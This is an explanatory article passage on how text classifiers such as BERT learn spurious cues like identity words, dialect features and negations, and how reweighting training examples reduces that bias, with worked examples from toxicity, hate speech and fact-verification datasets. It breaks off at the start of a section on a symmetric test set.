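# Reweighting Training Data to Reduce Bias in Text Classifiers, and Testing It Across Domains

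## How a text classifier picks up misleading cues, and what an example weight does

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. Websites use classifiers to sort user comments into toxic and non-toxic, and researchers have built others that detect hate speech or check a claim against evidence. Nearly all of them learn from examples. People label thousands of texts, and a training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its output mostly agrees with those labels. The model can reach that agreement by relying on misleading cues. If a harmless word appears mostly in texts with one label, the model learns to use the word alone as evidence for that label, and the finished classifier mislabels texts that use the word innocently.

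One remedy, reweighting, keeps the texts and their labels but weakens the link between the word and the label by giving some examples more influence on training than others. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate speech detection and racial bias mitigation in social media*, applied it to hate speech classifiers and then ran them on tweets in African American English from outside the training collection.

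### Misleading words in labelled texts

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic, with toxic meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man", though nothing in it is rude. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

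Those two figures imply that the word "gay" was a strong clue to toxicity. About 9.6% of the comments in a held-out sample were toxic. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was therefore roughly 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or 58%, so flagging every comment with the word would have been right more often than wrong.

A word like this is a spurious cue, meaning a feature of a text that goes with a label in the training data but does not determine the right answer. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding such cues, gives the statistical half of the definition as $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, which means that label $y$ is more or less common among texts with attribute $a$ than among texts in general. The formula alone is too broad, because the word "idiot" would satisfy it as easily as "gay" does, and "idiot" often does make a comment rude. Someone has to judge which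 associations are legitimate, because that cannot be determined from the counts.

The most important texts for what follows are counterexamples, which contain the cue but carry a different label from the one it suggests. One is "I am a gay man", correctly labelled non-toxic. Dixon and colleagues used a network that could take context into account, but the data contained so few counterexamples that ignoring context added little to the training error. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) state more generally, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, that unconstrained systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels. The resulting bias comes partly from the data and partly from the learning algorithm.

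A cue can be a single word or a longer phrase. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "gay" is a unigram and "did not" is a bigram. The spellings and grammar of a dialect can also be a cue if they correlate with a label.

### Fine-tuning, the loss and the weighted loss

Many of the classifiers in this literature start from BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. The base version has 12 layers and about 110 million adjustable parameters. Google pretrained it on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, which gave it a general statistical model of English before any training on labelled tweets. Fine-tuning adapts the network to a task. In its simplest form, BERT turns each text into a list of 768 numbers, a small new output layer turns that list into a probability for each label, and training adjusts the new layer and all of BERT together. Mozafari and colleagues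 needed only three passes of fine-tuning over their tweets.

Training requires a number that records how wrong the model is on each example. This is the loss, $L(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th text and $y_i$ its label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, searches for the parameters with the smallest average loss over all $n$ examples:

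$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i)$$

Every example counts equally here. Reweighting puts a number in front of each term:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, L(x_i, y_i)$$

The number $w_i$ is the example weight. Dropping the $1/n$ doesn't change which parameters are chosen, because it rescales every candidate's total by the same factor. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) write the weight as $1 + \alpha_i$ with $\alpha_i$ positive, so their method can only increase an example's influence. Mozafari and colleagues borrowed this method.

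Made-up losses for three sentences show what the weight does. Suppose training a toxicity classifier could produce either of two versions. Version A relies heavily on the word "gay", while version B uses more of the sentence and is less confident in every prediction.

| Text | Label | Loss, version A | Loss, version B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate all gay people" | toxic | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
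| "Thanks for fixing the link" | non-toxic | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| "I am a gay man" | non-toxic | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Sum with equal weights | | 1.1 | 1.2 | |
| Sum with the weights shown | | 2.9 | 2.0 | |

A loss of 0.4 corresponds to a probability of 67% for the correct label, so version B gets all three sentences right. Version A gives the third sentence only a 41% chance of being non-toxic, so it gets that one wrong. Ordinary training would still end at version A because its total loss is 1.1, compared with 1.2 for version B. Version A's low loss on the two easy sentences outweighs its high loss on the third. When the counterexample has a weight of 3, version B has the lower total loss.

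In practice, training moves the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, rather than comparing two finished versions. An example's weight multiplies its contribution to those steps, so a weight of 3 acts much like three copies of the sentence. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, note that weighting the loss and drawing the same examples more often are equivalent on average. Only the ratios between weights matter to the choice between A and B, since doubling every weight doubles both sums. Giving counterexamples more weight increases the loss from errors on them, but does not directly stop the model from using a misleading word. The extra weight changes the result only as long as the model has to trade one example off against another.

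### Measuring errors, overall and by group

Testing whether a classifier relies on a cue requires counting its errors separately for texts with and without that cue. The invented test below divides 1,000 comments by their true label and by whether they contain an identity word such as "gay".

| True label and content | Flagged as toxic | Passed as non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with identity word | 9 | 1 |
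| Toxic, without | 72 | 18 |
| Non-toxic, with identity word | 12 | 8 |
| Non-toxic, without | 18 | 862 |

Accuracy, the share of right answers, is 95.1%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, 81 of 111 or 73%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags, 81 of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is low whenever either is low. It is 77% for the toxic label and 97% for the non-toxic label. Macro F1 is the plain average over the labels, here 87%, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

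The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags, which here is 30 of 900, or 3.3%. The rate is 2% for non-toxic comments without an identity word, but 60% (12 of 20) for those with one.

Each row of the table is a group of examples that share a label and either all contain the cue or all lack it. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 40% here. Suppose a new version classified all twelve of those harmless comments correctly but made twelve new mistakes among the 880 harmless comments without the word. Accuracy, macro F1 and the overall false positive rate would stay the same, while worst-group accuracy would double to 80%. However, worst-group accuracy is unstable when groups are small. In a group of 20 comments, a single comment changes the figure by five percentage points.

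### Five datasets

Five datasets recur in the research on reweighting, and two of them consist of tweets. For the first, Mozafari and colleagues merged two overlapping sets, one by Zeerak Waseem alone and one by Waseem and Dirk Hovy, who had searched Twitter for slurs and terms connected with minorities. One productive search term was #MKR, the neutral hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, which drew many sexist tweets about its female contestants. For the second, Thomas Davidson and colleagues gathered tweets using HateBase, a list of hateful words and phrases, and had crowd workers label them. Their paper, *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), distinguishes hate speech from merely offensive language because people often use highly offensive terms in ways that are not hate speech.

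*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) describes CivilComments as a collection of reader comments from about fifty English-language news sites. Borkan and colleagues released nearly 2 million of these comments, with 450,000 annotated for the identities they mention. Most comparisons of methods use the version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for classifiers whose test data differ from their training data. That version pairs each of eight identities with each of two labels, giving 16 groups. The annotations record whom a comment is about but not who wrote it, so the dataset cannot show how a classifier treats a dialect.

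The other two datasets, MultiNLI and FEVER, use pairs of texts as input. MultiNLI is for natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traced how their habits left cues to the label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the contradiction that she is *not* taking money for them. A simple classifier could do well without the premise. In the inference data used in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis with "nobody is" was a contradiction. In FEVER, the classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Annotators made false claims by altering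 true ones, often with a negation, and Schuster and colleagues found that 83% of the appearances of "did not" in the training data were in claims labeled "refutes".

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Size | Known cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | Abuse on Twitter | racism 10.73%, sexism 21.15%, neither 68.12% | 19,697 tweets | Search terms such as #MKR |
| Davidson | Abuse on Twitter | hate 5.77%, offensive 77.43%, neither 16.80% | 24,783 tweets | Listed slurs; features of African American English |
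| CivilComments | Toxicity of news comments | toxic, non-toxic | 448,000 comments (*WILDS* version) | Mentions of an identity |
| MultiNLI | Inference between two sentences | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 206,175 training pairs (a common split) | "nobody", "no", "never", "nothing" |
| FEVER | Checking a claim against evidence | supports, refutes, not enough information | about 185,000 claims | Negations such as "did not" |

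### Why an in-domain test hides the fault

Developers usually judge a classifier by an in-domain test, which uses held-out examples from the same collection as the training data. The cue predicts the label there just as well as it did in training, so a classifier that relies on it scores well. The cue fails on few texts, so those errors barely lower accuracy. On the Wikipedia figures above, a classifier that wrongly flagged every harmless comment containing "gay" would lose about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

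Dixon and colleagues found that testing on held-out comments revealed neither their classifier's bias nor its later reduction. They trained a second classifier with 4,620 extra harmless passages, chosen to balance the identity words. On held-out comments, the AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, was 0.960 for the original and 0.959 for the new version. They then inserted identity words into stock phrases to make 77,000 artificial sentences. On these, the summed differences between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 74.13 for the original to 52.94 for the new version.

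Removing the cues from FEVER shows the same thing. FEVER's development set shares the "did not" cue with its training set, and BERT scored 86.2% there on claims that the evidence supports or refutes. Schuster and colleagues rewrote claims and evidence by hand so that no phrase in them predicted the label, and accuracy fell to 58.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The hand-written pairs could be harder for unrelated reasons, but muddled sentences are an unlikely explanation, because two people who labelled a sample of the rebuilt set agreed with its labels 94% of the time.

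Breaking down in-domain test results by group reveals some of what the average hides. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary training on MultiNLI gave 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on the worst group. For standard models, that group tends to be neutral pairs with a negation word, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). For CivilComments, *WILDS* reports 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group. The classifier tended to miss toxic comments that mention smaller religions, one of its weakest groups, but it also did worse on toxic comments generally because they are rare. Some of the CivilComments gap therefore comes from label imbalance, and some may come from raters who disagree more about certain groups.

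Recent work shows the same pattern. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on CivilComments and measured an overall error of 5.35%. The error was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity, and 16.7 points higher on comments that mention Black people. These groups had only 276 and 146 test comments, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The overall error was still low because about 18,200 of the 20,000 test comments mentioned no identity.

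Comparing error rates by group can also mislead if the test sentences differ between groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested large language models as hate speech classifiers. One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of these thirteen errors involved slurs reclaimed by members of the group, which the test can include only for some groups. When the researchers changed only the identity and kept the rest of the wording the same, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero.

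## Bias that comes from the data and bias that the learning algorithm adds

Data-driven bias comes from how people collected, sampled or labelled the texts. Algorithm-driven bias is bias that the model, its pretraining or the training procedure adds, including any amplification of bias already in the data. For example, if two developers fine-tune different networks on the same comments, one classifier may rely on the word "gay" far more than the other. Both classifiers learned to associate the word with the toxic label from the same comments, so the difference between them is algorithm-driven.

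Sources define these kinds of bias differently. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) contrasts data-driven bias with "design-driven" bias, which includes developers' choices of features, objectives and evaluation metrics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "algorithmic bias" is also shorthand for problems at any stage, including the collection of training data. In *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023) describe more than forty sources of bias and use "bias" only for systematic errors. A real difference between two populations is not a bias under their definition, even if it is unfair.

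Bias from pretraining is hard to classify because BERT's associations also come from data, namely Wikipedia and books. But someone who fine-tunes BERT on tweets gets those associations with the model, and collecting better tweets does not change the data they came from. This is why they count as algorithm-driven.

### Bias from sampling

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample would contain very few, so researchers often search for topics that attract abuse. The searches used to collect the Waseem tweets returned many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, but hardly any ordinary tweets about football.

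Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in two Twitter collections by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word appears in abusive tweets with how often it would appear there if words and labels were unrelated. One collection, by Founta and colleagues, came from a nearly random sample, and its top ten words were all profanities, insults or racial terms. In the other collection, the Waseem tweets, the top four words were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".

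To see how a classifier would treat such words, the researchers trained one on the Waseem tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged that at most 5% were, so at least 65% of the sample were false alarms.

The same words had been raising the classifier's in-domain score. Its macro F1 on the Waseem tweets fell from 80.5% to 74.7% when the researchers deleted 25 topic words, and to 76.3% when they instead deleted the 17 original search terms. A classifier could also score well by learning individual users' writing styles, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones.

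The classifier trained on Waseem's tweets had a macro F1 of 53% to 62% on five other collections. Classifiers trained on Founta's tweets and on a large set of Wikipedia comments scored about 85% on each other's data. Sampling may not explain all of this difference, because the Waseem collection also contains more implicit abuse, such as stereotypes expressed without any abusive word, which is harder to detect.

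### Bias from labelling

The people who label texts can add their own bias. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. Perspective, a toxicity tool from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. It gave a score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as equally harmless.

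Twitter does not record its users' dialects, so the researchers used a statistical model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The model estimates how closely a tweet's words match the language of Black or white neighbourhoods. Tweets it links to Black neighbourhoods are called AAE-aligned, and tweets it links to white neighbourhoods are called White-aligned. The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the Davidson tweets and with the label "abusive" at 0.35 in Founta's collection.

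Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives on held-out tweets by dialect.

| Collection | Label wrongly assigned | AAE-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Accuracy would have suggested the opposite, since on the Davidson tweets it was 94.3% for AAE-aligned tweets and 87.5% for White-aligned ones. The two AAE figures are consistent only if at least 87% of the AAE-aligned test tweets had the label "offensive". A classifier can be accurate on such a group by labeling nearly every tweet in it offensive.

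These false positive rates are calculated as if the crowd workers' labels were correct, so they show that a classifier uses dialect as evidence but can't show whether the labels are wrong. The correlations can't show that either, because Davidson's keyword search may have selected AAE-aligned tweets that contained listed words. Sap and colleagues therefore asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers given no extra information said that 42.5% of the AAE-aligned tweets could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers who also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race.

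All three groups of workers rated the same tweets, so sampling cannot explain the differences in their ratings. What annotators know about an author evidently affects their labels. The experiment is weaker evidence about which labels are right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and those reminded of race may have become lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced.

### How training amplifies an association

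Suppose that 100 comments contain a certain identity word and that 70 of them are toxic. The only other evidence is a score for the rest of the comment. In each class the scores follow a bell curve, and toxic comments score 0.9 standard deviations higher on average. The most accurate classifier would combine this score with the fact that 70% of these comments are toxic. It would flag about 64 of the 70 toxic comments and 21 of the 30 harmless ones, or 85 in total. The classifier would therefore label about 85% of the comments toxic when only 70% are, which is an example of bias amplification.

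The figures follow from a formula in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018):

$$B = 1 - p - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $B$ is the share of examples predicted to have the more common label minus $p$, the share that really have it. $D$ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.7$ and $D = 0.9$, $B$ is about 0.15. When the two labels are equally common, $B$ is zero. The classifier relies more on the base rate when the evidence is weaker. With $p = 0.75$ and $D = 0.5$, it gives the more common label to about 99% of examples.

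Leino and colleagues call this amplification unavoidable, in the sense that removing it lowers accuracy. In the example, a stricter threshold that flagged 70 comments would wrongly flag 14 harmless ones instead of 21, but it would miss 14 toxic comments instead of 6. Accuracy would fall from 74% to 72%.

Some bias amplification also makes a classifier less accurate. Leino and colleagues simulated data in which both classes were equally common and the best possible classifier had no bias. Each example had two strong features, one favouring each class, and many weak, noisy features that all favoured class 1. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps. When training data were scarce, the classifier gave the weak features too much influence and predicted class 1 too often, but more data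 reduced the effect.

Small errors of this kind add up. If a comment contains 20 words that are each slightly more common in toxic comments, and training overstates each word's contribution to the log-odds by 0.05, the total error is 1, which is enough to raise a 50% chance of toxicity to 73%. Leino and colleagues removed much of the bias by deleting overused features. In an image network trained to predict whether people would call a face attractive, this eliminated 95% of the bias in the predictions without reducing accuracy.

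Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested when amplification occurs by creating an association between group and class in image data. They randomly assigned the categories in standard image collections to a positive or a negative class. They inverted some of the images, like photographic negatives, and treated inverted and normal images as two groups. In one setting they inverted 30% of positive images and 70% of negative ones, so inversion was a clue to the class but had nothing to do with what the image showed. For each group, they compared how often the network predicted a class with how often that class occurred.

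Networks amplified the association between inversion and class when it was of intermediate strength. They couldn't do so when the two were unrelated or when inversion completely determined the class, because the association was either absent or already as strong as possible. Amplification was strongest early in training. The networks quickly became accurate on images that followed the association, while accuracy on the counterexamples rose much more slowly.

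Two further experiments suggested that the main reason was that inversion is easy to detect. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class and the pictured object was the group, the networks' early predictions were less biased than the data. They also blended each class image with a group image and varied how visible each was. Predictions were less biased than the data when the class image dominated, but bias rose as the group image became more visible and eventually exceeded the level in the data.

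The study covered only image tasks with two classes and two groups. Its result still suggests a reason to expect toxicity classifiers to amplify bias, because identity words are much easier to detect than rudeness.

### Separating the two kinds

Researchers can isolate the algorithm's share of the bias by keeping the data fixed and changing the model. Hall and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the same images and found more amplification in both very small and very large ones. A small network may learn only the easy cue, while a large one can use the cue to become more confident in its predictions. Amplification also depended on the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. The setting with the least amplification was nearly three times as strong as the most accurate one, so tuning for accuracy alone would not have found it.

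Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use a different comparison. They train a separate model for each group and measure the gap between the two groups' errors, which shows how much harder one group's data are to predict. Then they train one model on both groups and measure the gap again. If the gap is 2 points with separate models and 6 with the shared one, sharing a model has tripled it. In a mathematical analysis that covers only simplified linear models, they find that a shared model can widen the gap even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no spurious cue.

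*UNMASK* compares BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same basic design but was pretrained for longer on more text. After ordinary fine-tuning on CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa. On MultiNLI, however, RoBERTa relied on fewer of the known cues. Better pretraining seems to reduce reliance on some cues without removing the association between identities and toxicity.

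Another approach is to edit a cue out of a text without changing the meaning, and see whether the prediction changes. This tests whether a particular classifier uses the cue, which counting how often words appear with each label cannot do. However, it is hard to know which cues to test.

### UNMASK, from candidate cues to edited texts

*UNMASK* (August 2026) automates both the search and the test. For MultiNLI, it sampled 5,000 sentence pairs and proceeded as follows.

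1. A large language model read batches of pairs without their labels and proposed surface patterns that were not logically necessary to the task. It wrote each pattern as an executable rule, a line of code that is true or false for any pair. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word. Of 625 candidates, 172 remained after the researchers removed faulty and duplicate rules.
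2. The researchers ran every rule on the sample and tested whether it went with a label. An association had to be significant in one part of the sample, after a correction for the number of tests, and again in a part held back for replication. They kept the ten highest-scoring rules.
3. They checked how each classifier treated counterexamples. If a cue suggests "contradiction", a classifier that relies on it should wrongly predict "contradiction" more often when the cue is present than when it is absent. All ten cues passed for both networks.
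4. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrote sentence pairs to remove the cue with as few changes as possible. The rule confirmed that the cue had gone, and a different language model checked that the correct label was still the same. People who audited 100 accepted edits agreed in 94 cases.
5. The researchers compared each classifier's predictions before and after the edit. They counted a cue as used only if removing it lowered the probability of the suggested label by a statistically significant amount of more than about 3 percentage points.

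The strength of an association is measured by an odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Word overlap had the largest effect. When the premise and hypothesis shared more than two words, rewriting the pair to remove the overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by an average of 15 percentage points. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 percentage points. Three other cues to contradiction affected BERT but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa, although both networks were trained on the same data.

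The cue with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combines "always", "all" or "every" in the premise with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It failed the test for both networks. *UNMASK* takes this as evidence that a strong association in the data need not affect the classifier. That is true in principle, but this cue is a doubtful example because removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation did. The combination occurs in only about 1% of contradictions, so the researchers may have had too few pairs to establish an effect.

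As a check, they ran the procedure on two collections of film reviews. It found words such as "excellent" and "worst", with average odds ratios of about 5, which are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. The edits could test 13 of these cues and did not show that BERT relied on any of them. BERT may still have relied on them, because an edit has to preserve the opinion. Replacing "excellent" with other praise should therefore leave BERT's prediction the same.

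The CivilComments results show that the test cannot distinguish legitimate cues from illegitimate ones. It confirmed all ten candidate cues for both networks, including names of religions and racial groups. But derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are often legitimate evidence of toxicity, had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points.

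The effects of individual cues may also be overstated, because one edit often removes several cues at once. The search finds only patterns that fit into a short rule, so it misses differences of topic or style and would probably miss much of what distinguishes a dialect.

### Is bias mainly a data problem?

In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the same system would make everyone look African if its developers trained it on pictures from Senegal.

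Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that a procedure can be a source of bias, and gives the example of Toronto school boards that assigned online pupils to classes in alphabetical order before they had hired enough teachers. Children at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks for lessons, and most of those whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data could not have removed the bias. The example refutes the claim that procedures are always neutral, but it involves no machine learning and provides little evidence of how much bias training adds.

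Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that some model designs do more harm than others when trained on the same data, and that changing the design may be less work than collecting comprehensive data. Hooker's examples include the length of training and differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Both can affect accuracy for groups with few examples. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's argument that repairing the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes lead to harm and to label them completely, which they can rarely do.

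The experiments give each side some support. In Hall and colleagues' main experiment, removing the association from the data would have left nothing to amplify, as LeCun's view implies. But the amount of amplification on a given dataset depended on the network and its training, and Leino and colleagues produced bias from perfectly balanced classes. LeCun's remedy also assumes that better data are available, but *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* points out that a perfectly balanced dataset is often impossible to get because data about people reflect existing inequalities.

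### Why weights can act on both

Weighting examples is similar to repairing the data, since it has much the same effect as copying some texts. It also changes what the algorithm optimises, because the weights enter training through the loss. The 100 comments with an identity word show both effects. Giving each of the 30 harmless comments a weight of 7/3 makes their total weight 70, equal to that of the toxic ones. The word is then no longer associated with either label, and the best classifier for the weighted data would use only the score. This removes both the original association and the amplification. The classifier would flag 10 harmless comments instead of 21, but it would miss 23 toxic comments instead of 6.

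Reweighting may also counter the early reliance on easy cues that Hall and colleagues observed. When counterexamples to a cue get extra weight, relying on that cue reduces the loss less, starting with the first steps of training.

Neither effect helps if the labels are wrong. If a crowd worker has marked a harmless AAE-aligned tweet as offensive, giving that tweet a larger weight only reinforces the mistake. Reweighting also cannot supply missing counterexamples. If a collection contains only three harmless tweets about football, balancing them against hundreds of abusive ones would require very large weights, and the classifier might memorise those three.

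## Weights that cancel the link between phrases and labels

A fact-checking classifier should need the evidence to reach its verdict. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence, and it still chose the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, a leading system that used the evidence, scored 69.7%. BERT might have relied on facts from its pretraining on Wikipedia, so the researchers also trained an older network on claims alone. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word representations and 54.1% with random ones. World knowledge seems to have added little, and most of the accuracy came from patterns in the training claims.

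The patterns come from how people wrote the claims. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020), the makers of FEVER noticed that annotators were negating claims just by adding "not", and redesigned the writing tool to highlight such cases. Negation still remained a strong cue. The ten two-word phrases most closely tied to the label "refutes" include "did not" and "does not", but also "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to".

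### Finding the phrases

Schuster and colleagues ranked phrases by local mutual information, or LMI:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l) = p(w,l)\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

Here the first factor, $p(w,l)$, is the number of times phrase $w$ occurs in claims with label $l$, divided by the number of occurrences of all phrases. In the logarithm, $p(l\mid w)$ is the share of the occurrences of $w$ that are in claims with label $l$, and $p(l)$ is the share of all phrase occurrences that are in those claims. The logarithm is positive when the label is more common with $w$ than among all phrase occurrences.

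Ranking by $p(l\mid w)$ alone would put many rare phrases at the top of the list by chance. A phrase that occurs once has a share of 1 for its claim's label, so it would outrank "did not", whose share for "refutes" is 0.83. The logarithm has the same weakness. About 20% of FEVER's training claims are refuted, so the logarithm is roughly 1.4 for "did not" and 1.6 for a phrase seen once in a refuted claim. Multiplying by $p(w,l)$ ranks "did not" higher, because it is common and the other phrase occurs only once.

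LMI can also have the opposite problem and rank phrases highly just because they are frequent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* applied it to SNLI, an older inference dataset with three equally common labels. The top phrase for "contradiction" was "in the", which occurred 33,127 times, but only 42% of those occurrences were in contradictions. "Nobody is", a far stronger cue, ranked sixth. Replacing $p(w,l)$ with the logarithm of the count moved "nobody is" to first place.

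LMI is also useful for checking new data. *AmbiFC* (2021), which introduced a fact-checking dataset, applied it to claims derived from real questions. Models given only the claims reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for always choosing the most common label. This advantage is far smaller than in FEVER, where annotators deliberately altered claims.

### Computing the weights

The weights come from a separate calculation that doesn't use LMI and covers every phrase in the claims. Each training example $i$ gets an extra weight $\alpha_i \geq 0$, so that its total weight is $1+\alpha_i$. For phrase $w_j$ and label $c$, the bias is

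$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_i I[w_j \in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)\,I[y_i=c]}{\sum_i I[w_j \in x_i]\,(1+\alpha_i)}$$

The indicator $I[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the total weight of the claims that contain the phrase, and the numerator is the total weight of those that also have label $c$. With no extra weights, $b_j^c$ is the share of claims containing the phrase that have label $c$.

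The method then looks for the extra weights that minimise

$$\sum_{j} \max_c b_j^c + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The maximum picks out the label most strongly associated with each phrase. With three labels, it can't fall below one third, which it reaches when the phrase is equally common with all of them. The second term penalises large weights. Here $\lVert\alpha\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared $\alpha_i$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training then minimises the weighted loss, $\sum_i (1+\alpha_i)\,L(x_i,y_i)$. Because the weights depend only on the texts and labels, they can be computed before training and used with any network.

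### A phrase that occurs in ten texts

Suppose a phrase occurs in ten texts, eight with one label and two with the other. The more common label's share is 0.8. Setting $\alpha = 3$ for each of the two counterexamples raises their combined weight from 2 to 8, which lowers that share to 8/16, or 0.5.

Whether the method goes that far depends on $\lambda$. If this were the only phrase, and both counterexamples got the same $\alpha$, the objective would be

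$$\frac{8}{10+2\alpha} + \lambda\sqrt{2}\,\alpha$$

for $\alpha$ up to 3. Beyond 3 the other label has the larger share, so adding weight makes both terms worse. As $\alpha$ grows, the first term falls at a rate of $16/(10+2\alpha)^2$, which is 0.16 at the start and 0.0625 by the time $\alpha$ reaches 3. The penalty rises at a constant rate of $\lambda\sqrt{2}$. Extra weight is worth adding only while the fall is faster than the rise.

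| $\lambda$ | Extra weight on each counterexample | Larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.044 or less | 3 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.113 or more | 0 | 0.80 |

These thresholds apply to this phrase alone. In a real dataset each text contains many phrases, and the penalty covers all the weights together.

If all ten texts had the same label, the numerator and denominator of $b_j^c$ would be equal whatever the weights, and the share would stay at 1. For example, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI, always with the same label. Breaking this link requires new texts with other labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations* used a language model to change the premise until the label flipped, while keeping the hypothesis the same. After further training on such pairs, a classifier got both versions right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI data fell from 89.4%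 to 88.4%. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

### The symmetric test set

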